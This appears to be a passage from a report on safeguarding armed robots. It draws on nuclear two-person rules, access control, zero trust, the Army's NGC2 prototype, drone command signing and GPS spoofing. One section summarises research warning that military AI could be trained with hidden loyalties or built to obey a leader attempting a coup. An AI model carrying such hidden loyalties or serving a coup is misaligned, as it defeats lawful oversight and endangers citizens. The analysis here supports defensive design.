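This code was not strictly a permissive action link. Bellovin points out that those locks sit inside the warhead, while the Minuteman code controlled the missile. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) makes the same distinction and calls the missile's version the Positive Enable System. The difference would matter to someone who had stolen a warhead, but it hardly affects whether crews could launch on their own.

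Blair relies on the Air Force's own documents. A technical manual in force in 1973 tells crews to keep the eight code switches at zero under normal conditions. The launch checklist in the same manual has no step for entering a different code before unlocking the missiles, which suggests that the zeros were the code itself and not just a resting position. The 1978 checklist includes that step.

According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant letting one officer sleep on duty. To compensate, it removed the unlocking code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with the launch order.

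Blair's account is much better supported. The denial may be true in the narrow sense that no crew ever entered the code for a wartime launch. But whatever the digits were, the history shows that the code was inside the launch centres until 1977, so until then the two-person rule and the second crew's vote provided almost all the protection against an unauthorised launch. The Air Force now changes the codes every year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*.

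### When two people go wrong together

Suppose each person goes wrong with probability p = 1 in 10,000, the share of offenders in the vetting example. If two people must act together and their failures are independent, the probability that both go wrong is p², or 1 in 100 million.

But failures often have a common cause. Let b be the share of one person's failures whose cause also affects the other. The probability that both fail is then about

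bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. If b is 1 per cent, the first term is 1 in a million and the second is about 1 in 100 million. So if one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the rule is about a hundred times more likely to fail than if all failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two people required | Three people required |
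|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 1% | about 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

The last column assumes that the common cause affects all three people. In that case a third person adds almost nothing, and reducing b is a far better use of the effort.

Collusion is the most obvious reason both people might fail at once. One officer may recruit the other, or a criminal may threaten both officers' families, as happened to bank staff in the Belfast robbery. Habit is probably a more frequent cause. Someone who has confirmed a colleague's correct entries a thousand times may stop reading them. A lieutenant may also not want to contradict a major.

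A compromised screen is worse because it can mislead both people even when they are honest and alert. If altered software at a control station shows a civilian lorry as a military vehicle, two operators looking at that station will both approve the shot.

The second approver should therefore see different evidence, ideally at another station with different software. Choosing pairs at random and at short notice would make collusion harder. The second Minuteman vote also helps because it comes from different people in another place. There is no good public estimate of b for weapon crews, so the figures in the table show only how much b matters.

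### Always and never

Each extra approval also makes a genuine order more likely to fail. Lewis and Tertrais use Peter Feaver's term for this problem, the "always/never" dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when the legitimate authority orders its use and never otherwise.

The Department of Defense sets numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation. The chance that a weapon detonates prematurely must be at most one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each credible accident. Engineers can test a switch against fire and lightning, but they have no comparable test for whether two officers will conspire.

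Suppose that each officer has a 1 per cent chance of being unreachable when an order comes. If two officers must both approve, the order fails about 2 per cent of the time. If any two of three officers can approve, it fails only about 0.03 per cent of the time, or nearly 70 times less often. If each officer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly approving, adding the third raises the chance that two do so independently from 1 in 100 million to 3 in 100 million, a small increase in risk for the gain in reliability.

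### Any k of n key holders

Computers can enforce rules of this kind by requiring approval from any k of n key holders. Adi Shamir published one method, secret sharing, in 1979.

For k = 2, the scheme relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Let the secret be 7. A trusted machine picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the first holder the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). The first and third holders can see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3 and its value at x = 0 is 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point can have any value at x = 0. For k = 3 the machine uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and so on for higher k. Real systems do the arithmetic with very large numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

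The weak point is recovery, when the computer that combines the shares has the whole secret and could keep it. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each holder's device uses its share to produce part of a digital signature on one particular order. Any k parts combine into a complete signature that the robot can check, and the full signing key never needs to exist in one place. The robot stores only the public key for checking signatures, so capturing the robot does not enable anyone to sign orders.

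The hypothetical unit of 20 robots could require different approvals for different actions. Arming one robot might need approval from any two of the six operators at its station. An order to the whole fleet might need approval from three of five key holders: the officer in charge, a senior operator from each station, a senior maintainer and an officer at headquarters. A software update might need signatures from the supplier and two maintainers.

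Requiring two people greatly reduces the risk if operators act independently. With the same p, the chance that at least one of the 12 operators would misuse access is about 1 in 830. The chance that at least two would is about 66 × p², or 1 in 1.5 million, because 12 operators form 66 possible pairs.

Requiring a second signature protects updates less than it appears to. The supplier can no longer change all 20 robots alone, but maintainers who cannot read its code will probably sign whatever it sends. These maintainers do not meet the nuclear rule's condition that each person must be able to detect a wrong step by the other. A useful second signature has to come from somebody who has tested the update independently.

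If two people must approve an emergency stop, the second may arrive too late. The unit could let any operator pause the ten robots at their station and require two people to restart them. A hostile operator could then pause half the fleet, which is itself an unauthorised override and could lead to deaths during an attack. Letting one person pause the robots is still better for most tasks, because a pause is easier to reverse than a shot.

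### What carries over badly to robots

Missile officers can spend a whole career without carrying out a real launch order. But if each of the 20 robots needed approval from two operators ten times a day, the unit would make 400 decisions a day. The operators would soon make many of them out of habit, so b would rise just as the rule came into constant use.

Locks are also harder to justify on cheap weapons. A good lock adds very little to the price of a nuclear warhead, but if a drone costs $1,000 and a tamper-resistant lock costs $200, an army that fits the locks gets one-sixth fewer drones for its money. Commanders who lose drones every day may well prefer to have more drones without locks.

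Some weapons also have to act too quickly for two people to approve each shot. The Minuteman II launch sequence took less than five minutes, which would be far too slow for shooting down an incoming missile. Two officers can instead approve the mission in advance by setting the area, the kinds of target and the hours, but then no second person checks each shot. If someone later alters the robot's map, the robot could fire at the wrong place even though two honest people approved the mission.

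A robot that must receive a fresh code before firing is useless if an enemy jams its radio. If it carries the code, it can keep fighting, but the code is available to whoever captures the robot, much as the all-zeros Minuteman code was available to launch crews before 1977. An approval that expires after a few hours is a reasonable compromise, although the robot still needs rules for what to do when it loses contact.

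The second key need not be a person, and this idea from nuclear weapons carries over rather well to robots. Modern US warheads contain two independent switches that block the firing energy. The first opens only on a signal that a human has entered. The other typically opens only when sensors detect the motion of a weapon on its proper flight path. A robot could similarly have a separate circuit that keeps its weapon locked outside an approved area. Unlike a person, a location sensor cannot be bribed or lose concentration, but it can be deceived. Bellovin suspects that someone could fake the inputs to the warhead's sensors too.

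Two-person approval suits rare actions with large effects, such as arming a robot for a mission, changing its limits, updating its software or commanding the whole fleet. It is poorly suited to individual shots. An air-defence robot that protects a ship has to prioritise firing whenever it is needed, while a robot that guards a road near a town should prioritise never firing without authorisation.

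### When the order comes from the top

In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering, who was training as a Minuteman missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and discharged him in 1975 for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. At his hearing, the Air Force argued that launch officers have no "need to know" whether a launch order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. He later insisted that he would have obeyed a launch order.

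The sealed authenticator proves only that a launch order is genuine. The president alone can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons, and the two-person rule does not apply to that decision. *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate* (Jacobson, 2018) reported that no Cabinet member could curb this authority. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) called for major changes to constrain a president who wanted to strike first without apparent cause.

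The president's subordinates may still act as a check on a launch order. Lewis and Tertrais mention at least one submarine captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification for such an order in peacetime. But they expect that discipline would lead crews to obey in the vast majority of cases, and that in a crisis they might obey even an irrational order. They recommend that Congress try to require the president to consult the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs when time allows, without giving any of them a veto.

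An unlawful order is an unauthorised override even if a president gives it, but an insane order that is lawful is not, though it may do more harm than an unlawful one.

Robots have no crew who might refuse either kind of order. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), warns that a head of state could press for military systems that put his commands first, despite the legal limits on his power, and that competing countries could rush such systems into service. It also warns that someone could train hidden loyalties into a model.

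The paper proposes that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that independent groups should test whether they do. It also proposes that governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup.

Requiring machines to follow the law is the most attractive of these proposals and the hardest to implement. Whether an order is lawful may depend on facts that the robot cannot see, or on an emergency decree that no court has yet reviewed. A robot that can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones by mistake, and an enemy who learns how to trigger a refusal can shut it down. A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. For example, armed robots could stay locked while inside their own country unless key holders outside the president's control, perhaps including a judge, also approved their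 use. However, the robots might then be locked during a surprise attack on the capital.

Buying from several suppliers costs more and makes it harder for systems to work together. It also protects less than it seems to if the suppliers build on the same underlying model, because one flaw in that model could affect all their systems. The two-person rule is weaker for the same reason when a common cause can affect both people.

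In many countries the head of state lawfully commands all the armed forces, which raises a constitutional objection to limiting how much force one person can direct. Dividing the ability to make robots act among many officers, as is already done with nuclear missiles, largely answers this objection, because a president would still have the authority to command every robot. Setting the limit is harder, because small forces have carried out successful coups while the rest of the army stood aside. A leader who wants loyal robots is unlikely to limit himself, so a legislature would have to write the limit into law, preferably before the army buys the robots.

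## Controlling who can do what in command software

A rule that two operators must approve an order works only if the software can identify them and check what each is allowed to do. It also grants or refuses the far more numerous routine requests that no second person reviews.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an operator in the hypothetical unit wants to send robot 7 to a grid square. She logs in with a smart card and a PIN, so a thief would need both. The control station also proves its identity, with a secret key held in one of its chips, because even a genuine operator's login is suspicious if it comes from an unknown laptop.

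The station passes her request to a program that decides on access, which looks up her role, her clearance and whether she is on duty. She is an operator at station A, and operators there may move robots 1 to 10, so she may move robot 7. The program also checks that the grid square lies inside the area approved for the mission. It refuses the request if any answer is no or is missing. Refusing by default is safer than keeping a list of forbidden requests, because designers can't foresee every bad request but can list the requests an operator needs to make.

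An operator's role determines what she may do, and her clearance limits what she may see. For example, she may be authorised to move a robot but not cleared to know why a grid square is closed. The software should then refuse to send the robot there and withhold the reason.

A component called a policy enforcement point lets an order through or blocks it. Like a permissive action link, it should sit on the one path that every order must take. The system then records the request and the decision.

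An administrator assigns permissions to roles and people to those roles. When an operator transfers to maintenance, a single role change replaces her old permissions with new ones. For decades, Pentagon staff applied for access on a paper form, which could take weeks. *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026), a notice from the Pentagon's chief information officer, announced an automated procedure that takes hours and removes access as soon as someone leaves. Removing access quickly is probably the bigger security gain, since a forgotten account still works for anyone who has its password.

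### What one broad role exposes

A sensible set of permissions for the unit, in the arrangement where each station commands ten robots, might look like this:

| Role | People | Move robots | Arm robots | Load software | Change permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 12 | Own ten | Own ten, with a second operator | No | No |
| Maintainer | 6 | No | No | One robot at a time, by cable | No |
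| Supplier | 1 | No | No | All 20, with two maintainers' signatures | No |
| Administrator at headquarters | 1 | No | No | No | Yes, with a second approval |

Twelve operators can each move ten of the 20 robots, which makes 120 combinations of a person and a robot. Maintainers sometimes need to drive a robot into the workshop, and the quickest solution is to let their role move any robot. That adds another 120 combinations, because each of the six maintainers can then move all 20 robots, which no operator can do alone. Someone who stole a single maintainer's login could send the whole fleet away from its posts.

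A narrower permission would let a maintainer drive only the robot booked in for repair, at walking pace and with its weapon disconnected. If each maintainer works on one robot at a time, this adds six combinations instead of 120. But somebody has to keep the repair bookings up to date, and a maintainer who finds a broken robot at night may have to wait for a booking.

The administrator needs the closest watching. He cannot arm a robot, but without the second approval he could get around the two-person rule by creating two false operators and using one to approve the other's order.

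### Keeping a record

A useful log entry records the time, user, station, robot and action, and whether the software allowed the action. Refusals should be logged too, because if a maintainer tries and fails 30 times to open the arming menu, someone should talk to him about it.

Logging can deter a wrongful order, help investigators afterwards and clear innocent people, but it does not block the order. It may be the only technical safeguard against a rogue officer with valid permissions. Jack Teixeira's unit had no log of what its night crews printed.

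The log is of little use if the people it covers can edit it. The unit can send each entry immediately to a separate computer that the unit's administrator does not control. Each entry can also include a short value computed from the previous entry, so that a deletion leaves a visible break in the chain. The Pentagon's new procedure for granting access keeps a permanent, unchangeable record of this kind.

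Somebody also has to read the log. If each of the 20 robots receives 30 movement orders a day, the log gains 600 entries, and monitoring software that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them produces six false alarms daily. Because unauthorised orders are rare, most alarms would be false, which is the base-rate problem again. The unit could have a person review every entry on arming, software changes and permissions, and leave routine movements to the monitoring software.

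### Zero trust

On older networks, computers tend to trust any user who has logged in. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request, wherever it comes from. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) lists the design's assumptions, including that an enemy is already inside the network. Zero trust also requires the system to log each transaction and watch for abnormal behaviour.

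Suppose an intruder takes over the laptop that the unit uses to order spare parts. On an older network, the server that holds the robots' software might accept his connection because the laptop is on the same network. With zero trust, the server requires proof of identity from both the user and the device, and it also checks what the account is permitted to do. The spare-parts account has no permission to load software, so the intruder can use it to order parts but not to tamper with the robots.

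The name "zero trust" exaggerates, because everyone still has to trust the program that makes access decisions and the tools that administer it. The control plane is the part of a computing platform used to administer everything else on it. An intruder who reaches it may be able to rewrite the permissions. This may have been possible on the Air Force's Cloud One platform, where intruders reportedly reached the control plane despite a zero trust design.

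John Kindervag, who devised the zero trust model, told Bernstein that many people wrongly treat it as a checklist rather than a strategy (*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, 2026). He said if a zero trust system fails, the cause is "a policy failure in some part of the process". This is useful advice to an administrator, but it makes the model very hard to prove wrong, because any breach counts as a mistake in applying it.

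### The 2027 deadline

The Pentagon published its first zero trust strategy in October 2022. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) reports that every part of the department must achieve 91 outcomes, the minimum or "target level", on its unclassified and secret networks by the end of fiscal 2027. Another 61 outcomes are due by fiscal 2032. An Air Force notice, *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*, gives the 2027 deadline as 30 September.

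By February 2025 the department's 58 components (its services and agencies) had completed 14 per cent of the target-level work, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). That had taken 28 months, or half a percentage point a month, and 31 months remained before the deadline. At the same pace the department would reach about 30 per cent by then, and to finish on time it would have to work more than five times as fast. The projection is probably too low, because projects of this kind often start slowly, with planning and purchasing coming before anything counts as complete.

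Some organisations were behind even on planning. The inspector general found that four of the 11 components examined had not submitted a complete plan. Some officials said they first had to find out what computer equipment they had. In *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), GAO found that four of 24 major business computing programmes had no plan for meeting the zero trust deadline.

The deadline still stood in November 2026, but the Pentagon was only then looking for a company to build a prototype of its new identity system. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, reports the faults that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) listed in the current system. The lists of users are fragmented, and a tool that lets people work across the armed services causes severe delays. Older software cannot base access on changing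 facts about a user, and some procedures do not keep roles separate.

Each of these faults would affect the operator's request to move robot 7. If two lists disagree about her role, the software may reject a valid order or accept one from someone who has left. If the software cannot account for changing facts, it cannot check whether she is on duty.

The people who run these systems also need skill. Harper (2026) reported in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* that DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, said expecting a combat command to operate a complex zero trust network without training "is a dream". Some components will therefore probably record their 91 outcomes as complete before their checks work well.

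### Why weapons come last

The law behind this work covers both weapon systems and office networks, but the 2027 deadline does not apply to weapon systems. In November 2024 Randy Resnick, the head of the Pentagon's zero trust office, said adversaries wanted to get into weapons to prevent their launch or interfere with their GPS coordinates. Breaking Defense's *As adversaries attack, Pentagon’s zero trust office shifts focus* quotes him promising initial guidance for weapons.

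Five months later, Resnick suggested a zero trust target of fiscal 2035 or later for weapons, and questioned whether zero trust made sense for all of them. *DoD floats 2035 as goal for zero trust in weapons systems* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that he told an audience that equipment inside a weapon's skin was "not our expertise". His December 2025 slides, *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025), give provisional dates of 2030 and 2033 for operational technology (computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power supplies) but no date for weapons.

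| Kind of system | Minimum level due | Advanced level due |
|---|---|---|
| Office and secret networks | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2032 |
| Operational technology | Fiscal 2030 (provisional) | Fiscal 2033 (provisional) |
| Weapon systems | No date in December 2025 | No date in December 2025 |

Defence leaders were working to secure older hardware in December 2026, according to *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026). In the hypothetical unit, the control stations might count as ordinary computers and fall under the 2027 deadline, while the robots would not. An order could then pass strict checks at the station and reach a robot whose own components accept any command.

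There are good reasons to be cautious about adding checks. Resnick pointed out that operators can't shut down a system that controls water or power whenever someone attacks it, because the shutdown would achieve what the attacker wanted. It would be even worse if a weapon refused an order because a check timed out while a missile was on its way. These risks are a reason to choose checks carefully, but they don't justify leaving out those that take a fraction of a second.

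### An Army prototype with open access

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) shows what can happen when basic checks are missing. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers: the applications that soldiers use, a shared store of data, the computers, and the radio and satellite links. NGC2 is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace, so that a commander can see everything in one place.

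Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype of NGC2 with Palantir, a data analytics company, and other partners. Anduril said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks later. By the end of September it was publicising an exercise in which soldiers had used the system to fire 26 live howitzer missions. NGC2 carries orders to weapons, though it is not itself a weapon.

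On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army CIO's office, signed a memo calling for the prototype to be treated as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* sets out the findings. Any authorised user could access all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and the platform did not log what users did. It also ran applications from outside companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws still to be assessed.

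Of the checks for robot 7, the prototype could identify the user but did not check role or clearance, apply least privilege or keep a record. Every authorised user therefore had nearly the broadest possible role. Without a log, the Army also could not tell afterwards whether anyone had misused the prototype. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," according to the memo.

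The 25 flaws were already rated as severe, while the 600 or more in the other three applications were still awaiting assessment. Many such findings turn out to be harmless or impossible to exploit. But the Army did not yet know how many of the 600 were serious, and one serious flaw can be enough to let an attacker in.

Chiulli's memo also criticised "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to Pomerleau in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The memo warned of both insiders and outside attackers.

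Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's CIO, Leonel Garciga, Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped to sort the flaws by urgency and reduce them. Collins (2025) reported that the Army had identified and resolved the risks in an earlier version.

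Anduril and Garciga have a fair point, since an early prototype is the right place to find flaws and the memo is evidence that somebody was looking for them. Palantir's reply is narrower than it sounds, because a component can have no known flaw and still be part of a system that shows everything to everyone. None of the replies explains why soldiers were using a platform without a log, a basic feature that designers would not normally leave until the end.

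### What changed by August 2026

Eleven months after the memo, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. The Army has turned away vendors that could not meet its requirements. Its cyber command has tested the platform's defences and passed the results to the developers.

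During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators worked out whether someone had compromised it. This is an improvement on a platform that could not monitor what its users were doing. But one incident is not enough to establish how many compromised applications the tools would miss, or how often they would quarantine an uncompromised one.

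The scans address the memo's concerns about outside software much better than its concerns about users, because an application that passes every scan can still show secret data to a soldier who has no need for it. Garciga said the Army had reduced the risks, presumably including those from user permissions, but the Army has published far less about permissions than about scanning.

The risk also grows with the number of applications. Suppose each of 40 applications has a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw that the scans miss. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is about 55 per cent (1 − 0.98^40). The Army should therefore assume that some application is unsafe and limit what each one can reach, just as it would limit a person's access. An application that plans fuel deliveries, for example, does not need to send orders to a drone.

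In October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more command and control applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). It has also chosen Anduril's Lattice software as the common data layer, including for a division where Lockheed Martin had been building a rival prototype (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*). A common layer gives the Army one place to enforce permissions, but a flaw there could affect every unit that uses it. The Army tentatively plans for 11 divisions and four corps to use it by the end of fiscal 2032.

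The Army declared the system "ready to scale" in July 2026. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued in *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026) that the biggest risk was moving too slowly. He may be right about the risk of losing a battle, because slow command software can get soldiers killed. But early that year, the Army's own test reports still listed a review of system vulnerabilities as a task for future events. According to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026), III Armored Corps was receiving the computers and communication links by September, and I Corps was due to start receiving software for the full system in October.

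Stanton wants to automate more of network defence because people alone cannot keep up with attackers who use AI. He also warns that an automatic change to a network's settings could have serious knock-on effects in war. An AI agent that changes permissions has the administrator's role, the most dangerous in the table. One compromise would be to let the agent withdraw permissions on its own but require a person to grant them. Even then, a mistaken withdrawal could lock an operator out during an attack.

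### Passwords in combat gloves

An earlier version of the NGC2 tablet software made soldiers repeatedly enter long, complex passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division was testing the system, told Axios that commanders had pushed the vendors to redesign it. Soldiers now log in once, and other security checks run in the background.

The old login was also slow. If each of the hypothetical unit's 12 operators logged in 20 times a day and took 30 seconds each time, together they would spend two hours a day logging in. People under that kind of pressure tend to write the password on the tablet, leave the tablet unlocked or share one login among the crew. Sharing a login is especially harmful because the log then shows the wrong person's name.

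A login can be made easier without making it less secure. A tablet can store a secret key in a chip and unlock it with a six-digit PIN, which is much easier to type in gloves than a long password. A thief who has only the PIN cannot log in without the tablet. A limit on wrong attempts, like the one on nuclear weapon locks, protects a stolen tablet against someone guessing the PIN.

With a single login, the software doesn't keep checking that the same person is holding the tablet. If a soldier drops an unlocked tablet, whoever picks it up has her permissions until it locks itself or somebody cancels her access. If she takes an hour to notice the loss, the finder may have had her permissions for that long. An automatic lock after five idle minutes would shorten that time considerably, but it would also blank the map of a soldier who is watching it without touching the screen.

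The software could instead require stronger checks for riskier actions. One login a day might be enough to view the map, while moving a robot would require the PIN again and arming one would require the PIN and a second operator. A thief with an unlocked tablet could then still see where the robots are, but could not command them. Under the access rules described in the 2025 memo, the same thief could have opened every application and all the data without being logged. A single login is therefore much safer when it grants narrow permissions.

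Cancelling a lost tablet's access stops the servers from accepting its requests, but it does not erase a map already stored on the device. The cancellation also takes effect only on systems that receive it. During the exercise, some soldiers lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. If a control station loses its link to headquarters, it must either refuse everyone or rely on its last saved list of permissions. A saved list that expires after 12 hours lets legitimate operators keep working during a short break in contact, but a stolen login could also remain valid at that station for up to 12 hours.

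## Securing the link between operator and machine

An order that passes every check at the control station still has to reach the robot, usually by radio. Anyone in range can listen to a radio signal, and anyone with a transmitter can send one. The link therefore needs three separate protections. Encryption scrambles a message so nobody without the key can read it. Authentication shows that the message came from someone who holds the key and that nobody altered it on the way. Freshness means the receiver rejects an old message that somebody resends.

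### Why encryption is not enough

An enemy who records the encrypted order sending a robot to a bridge cannot read it, but he can see the robot drive off. If he transmits the recording the next day, the robot can still decrypt it and may drive to the bridge again. With some kinds of encryption, an enemy can also alter a message that he cannot read.

A message authentication code (MAC) prevents both tricks if it covers a counter as well as the command. It is a short value, or tag, that the station computes with a secret key it shares with the robot:

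tag = MAC(key, counter, command)

The station sends the counter, the command and the tag. The robot computes the tag itself and accepts the order only if the two tags match and the counter has advanced. If the bridge order had counter 5,001 and the robot has since reached 5,640, the robot rejects a recording of that order. If the enemy changes the counter to 5,641, the tag no longer matches, and the enemy cannot compute a new one without the key.

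The command should also name the robot it is meant for. Otherwise, if all 20 robots in the hypothetical unit share a key, a recorded order to robot 7 might work on robot 8.

A simple counter does not show whether a message was delayed. If an enemy blocks an order and delivers it ten minutes later, the order's counter may still be the highest the robot has received. Using the time as the counter solves this, because the robot can then reject anything too old. Encryption protects confidentiality and a MAC protects integrity, but neither can restore a message that a jammer has drowned out, so availability needs other defences.

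### How hard it is to forge a MAVLink command

MAVLink is an open protocol for messages between drones and their ground stations. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes an optional signature in version 2. The sender computes it from the whole message, a timestamp and a 32-byte secret key, and keeps the first 48 bits of the result. The timestamp counts time since the start of 2015 in units of 10 microseconds and must increase with every message on a link. The receiver discards a signed message if the signature is wrong or the timestamp is older than the previous one or more than a minute behind the receiver's own. The receiver would therefore reject an order that an enemy delayed by ten minutes but might accept one delayed by 30 seconds.

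There are 2^48, or about 281 trillion, possible signatures. An intruder without the key who tried 1,000 of them a second on one false command would need about 8,900 years to try them all. On average he would find the right one halfway through:

2^48 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 4,500 years

An attacker guessing signatures would also send 86 million wrong ones a day, which even careless monitoring should detect. With a stolen key, he would need only one attempt, and a longer signature would not help.

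MAVLink's term "signature" is slightly misleading because the same key both makes and checks a signature. A key taken from a captured robot can therefore also sign orders. Signing also does not encrypt the message.

Users also have to switch the protection on. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that this open-source autopilot has signing disabled by default and accepts every message until someone both enables signing and loads a key. A unit that only changed the setting could easily believe its drones were protected when they were not. The simplest check is to send each drone an unsigned command and confirm that the drone rejects it.

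### Getting keys to the robots

Schneier writes in *Intercepting Predator Video* that encryption is the easy part and key management the hard part. Somebody has to produce, guard and transport the keys, then destroy them after use. MAVLink's instructions are to send a key only over a secure connection, such as a USB cable, and to keep it out of the drone's logs.

The hypothetical unit could use one key for the whole fleet or a different key for each robot.

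| | One key for all 20 | One key per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that a thief with one key could command | 20 | 1 |
| Other robots that need a new key after an enemy captures one | 19 | 0 |
| Messages needed to stop the ten robots at one station | 1 | 10 |

Separate keys are better for this unit. They need more record-keeping but not more visits, since a maintainer has to load a key into every robot in either case. If each visit takes five minutes, replacing a shared key after a robot is captured takes about an hour and a half, during which the captor may be able to command the other robots. Separate keys protect less against the loss of a control station, which holds ten keys.

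Sending new keys over a network is much faster than carrying them by cable, but it has proved unreliable even for the Pentagon. Its test office, DOT&E, assessed the department's Key Management Infrastructure, which supplies keys for GPS, military satellites and many other systems. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), users in a test that ended in January 2025 could order, generate and transfer keys. Network delivery worked until an upgrade broke the connections. The office judged the system effective apart from this fault, but "not operationally suitable" because of problems with support, training and upkeep. It had not yet assessed how well the system resists a cyber-attack.

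The other programme, Public Key Infrastructure, issues digital certificates, which tie a public key to a person or device. A robot could use a certificate to recognise a genuine control station. The National Security Agency (NSA) declared the programme fully deployed in April 2025. DOT&E had earlier found that the part serving devices could not withstand a moderately capable cyber-attacker. The programme then dealt with all except one of the problems but did not run another operational cyber test of that part before the decision to deploy.

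The two programmes show that a well-funded organisation can have strong cryptography and still struggle to deliver keys, though the details are classified and neither finding is evidence that anyone stole a key. If delivery fails, units may keep old keys too long or switch off the protection, and either makes a stolen key or a false order more useful to an enemy.

### The Predator video

The difficulty of distributing keys also helps to explain why US Predator drones sent video to the ground unencrypted. Militants in Iraq picked it up with cheap software made for the public. In December 2008 US forces captured a Shia militant whose laptop held video from the drones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. They found much more in July 2009.

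Senior officers had discussed the weakness in 2004 and 2005. De Luce (2009) reports in *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* that the officers mainly feared that Russia or China would doctor the video to mislead commanders, and assumed that insurgents could not exploit it. There was no evidence that the militants could control the drones.

Schneier explains that the Air Force had always encrypted the commands. The pilots sat at desks on US bases, where managing keys was fairly simple. The video had to reach troops and allies in the field, many of whom lacked clearances, and a missing key could leave a soldier without pictures he needed. He thought leaving the video unencrypted was "almost certainly the right decision", because random footage without context was of little use to militants.

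His argument is persuasive about eavesdropping, but it doesn't address the fear of doctored video. Preventing that requires authentication, which can work without giving viewers a secret key. The drone could sign its video, and viewers could check the signature with a public key. Militants could still watch, but they could not pass off false video as genuine. The Predator's equipment may not have been able to do this in 2009.

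The video feed is still a weak point in Ukraine, where pilots steer small drones by watching the camera picture. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, describes it as an acute vulnerability for both sides. A pilot who loses the picture can't steer, even if his commands still reach the drone.

### False satellite signals

A robot also acts on signals that do not come from its operator, such as those from navigation satellites. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by 300 metres. The signals are very weak when they arrive, and ordinary civilian GPS signals have carried no proof of origin. An attacker can therefore send a stronger false signal, which is known as spoofing, and make the receiver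 calculate the wrong position. A robot ordered to stay inside an approved area would then stay inside the wrong area, even though nobody had forged an order.

In June 2012, a University of Texas team tested whether false signals could mislead its own civilian drone, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe in *Drone Hack* how they set the drone to hover at about 60 feet and sent the signals from a hilltop some 620 metres away. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control.

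False GPS data corrupted the drone's height estimate even though the drone took its height from an altimeter, because its software also used the vertical speed from GPS. An independent sensor is therefore useful as a cross-check only if the software does not mix the false data into its reading.

The team controlled the drone only briefly, and found that precise steering would be much harder than causing a crash. The result also applies only to civilian signals. Shepard and colleagues recommended requiring civilian drones over 18 pounds to resist spoofing, except in recreational use. Their own drone weighed about 10 pounds, so the rule would not have covered it.

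Military navigation receivers can use encrypted signals, which are extremely hard to imitate without the key. An enemy can still jam these signals, and because the receivers need keys, a failure in key distribution can affect navigation as well as commands.

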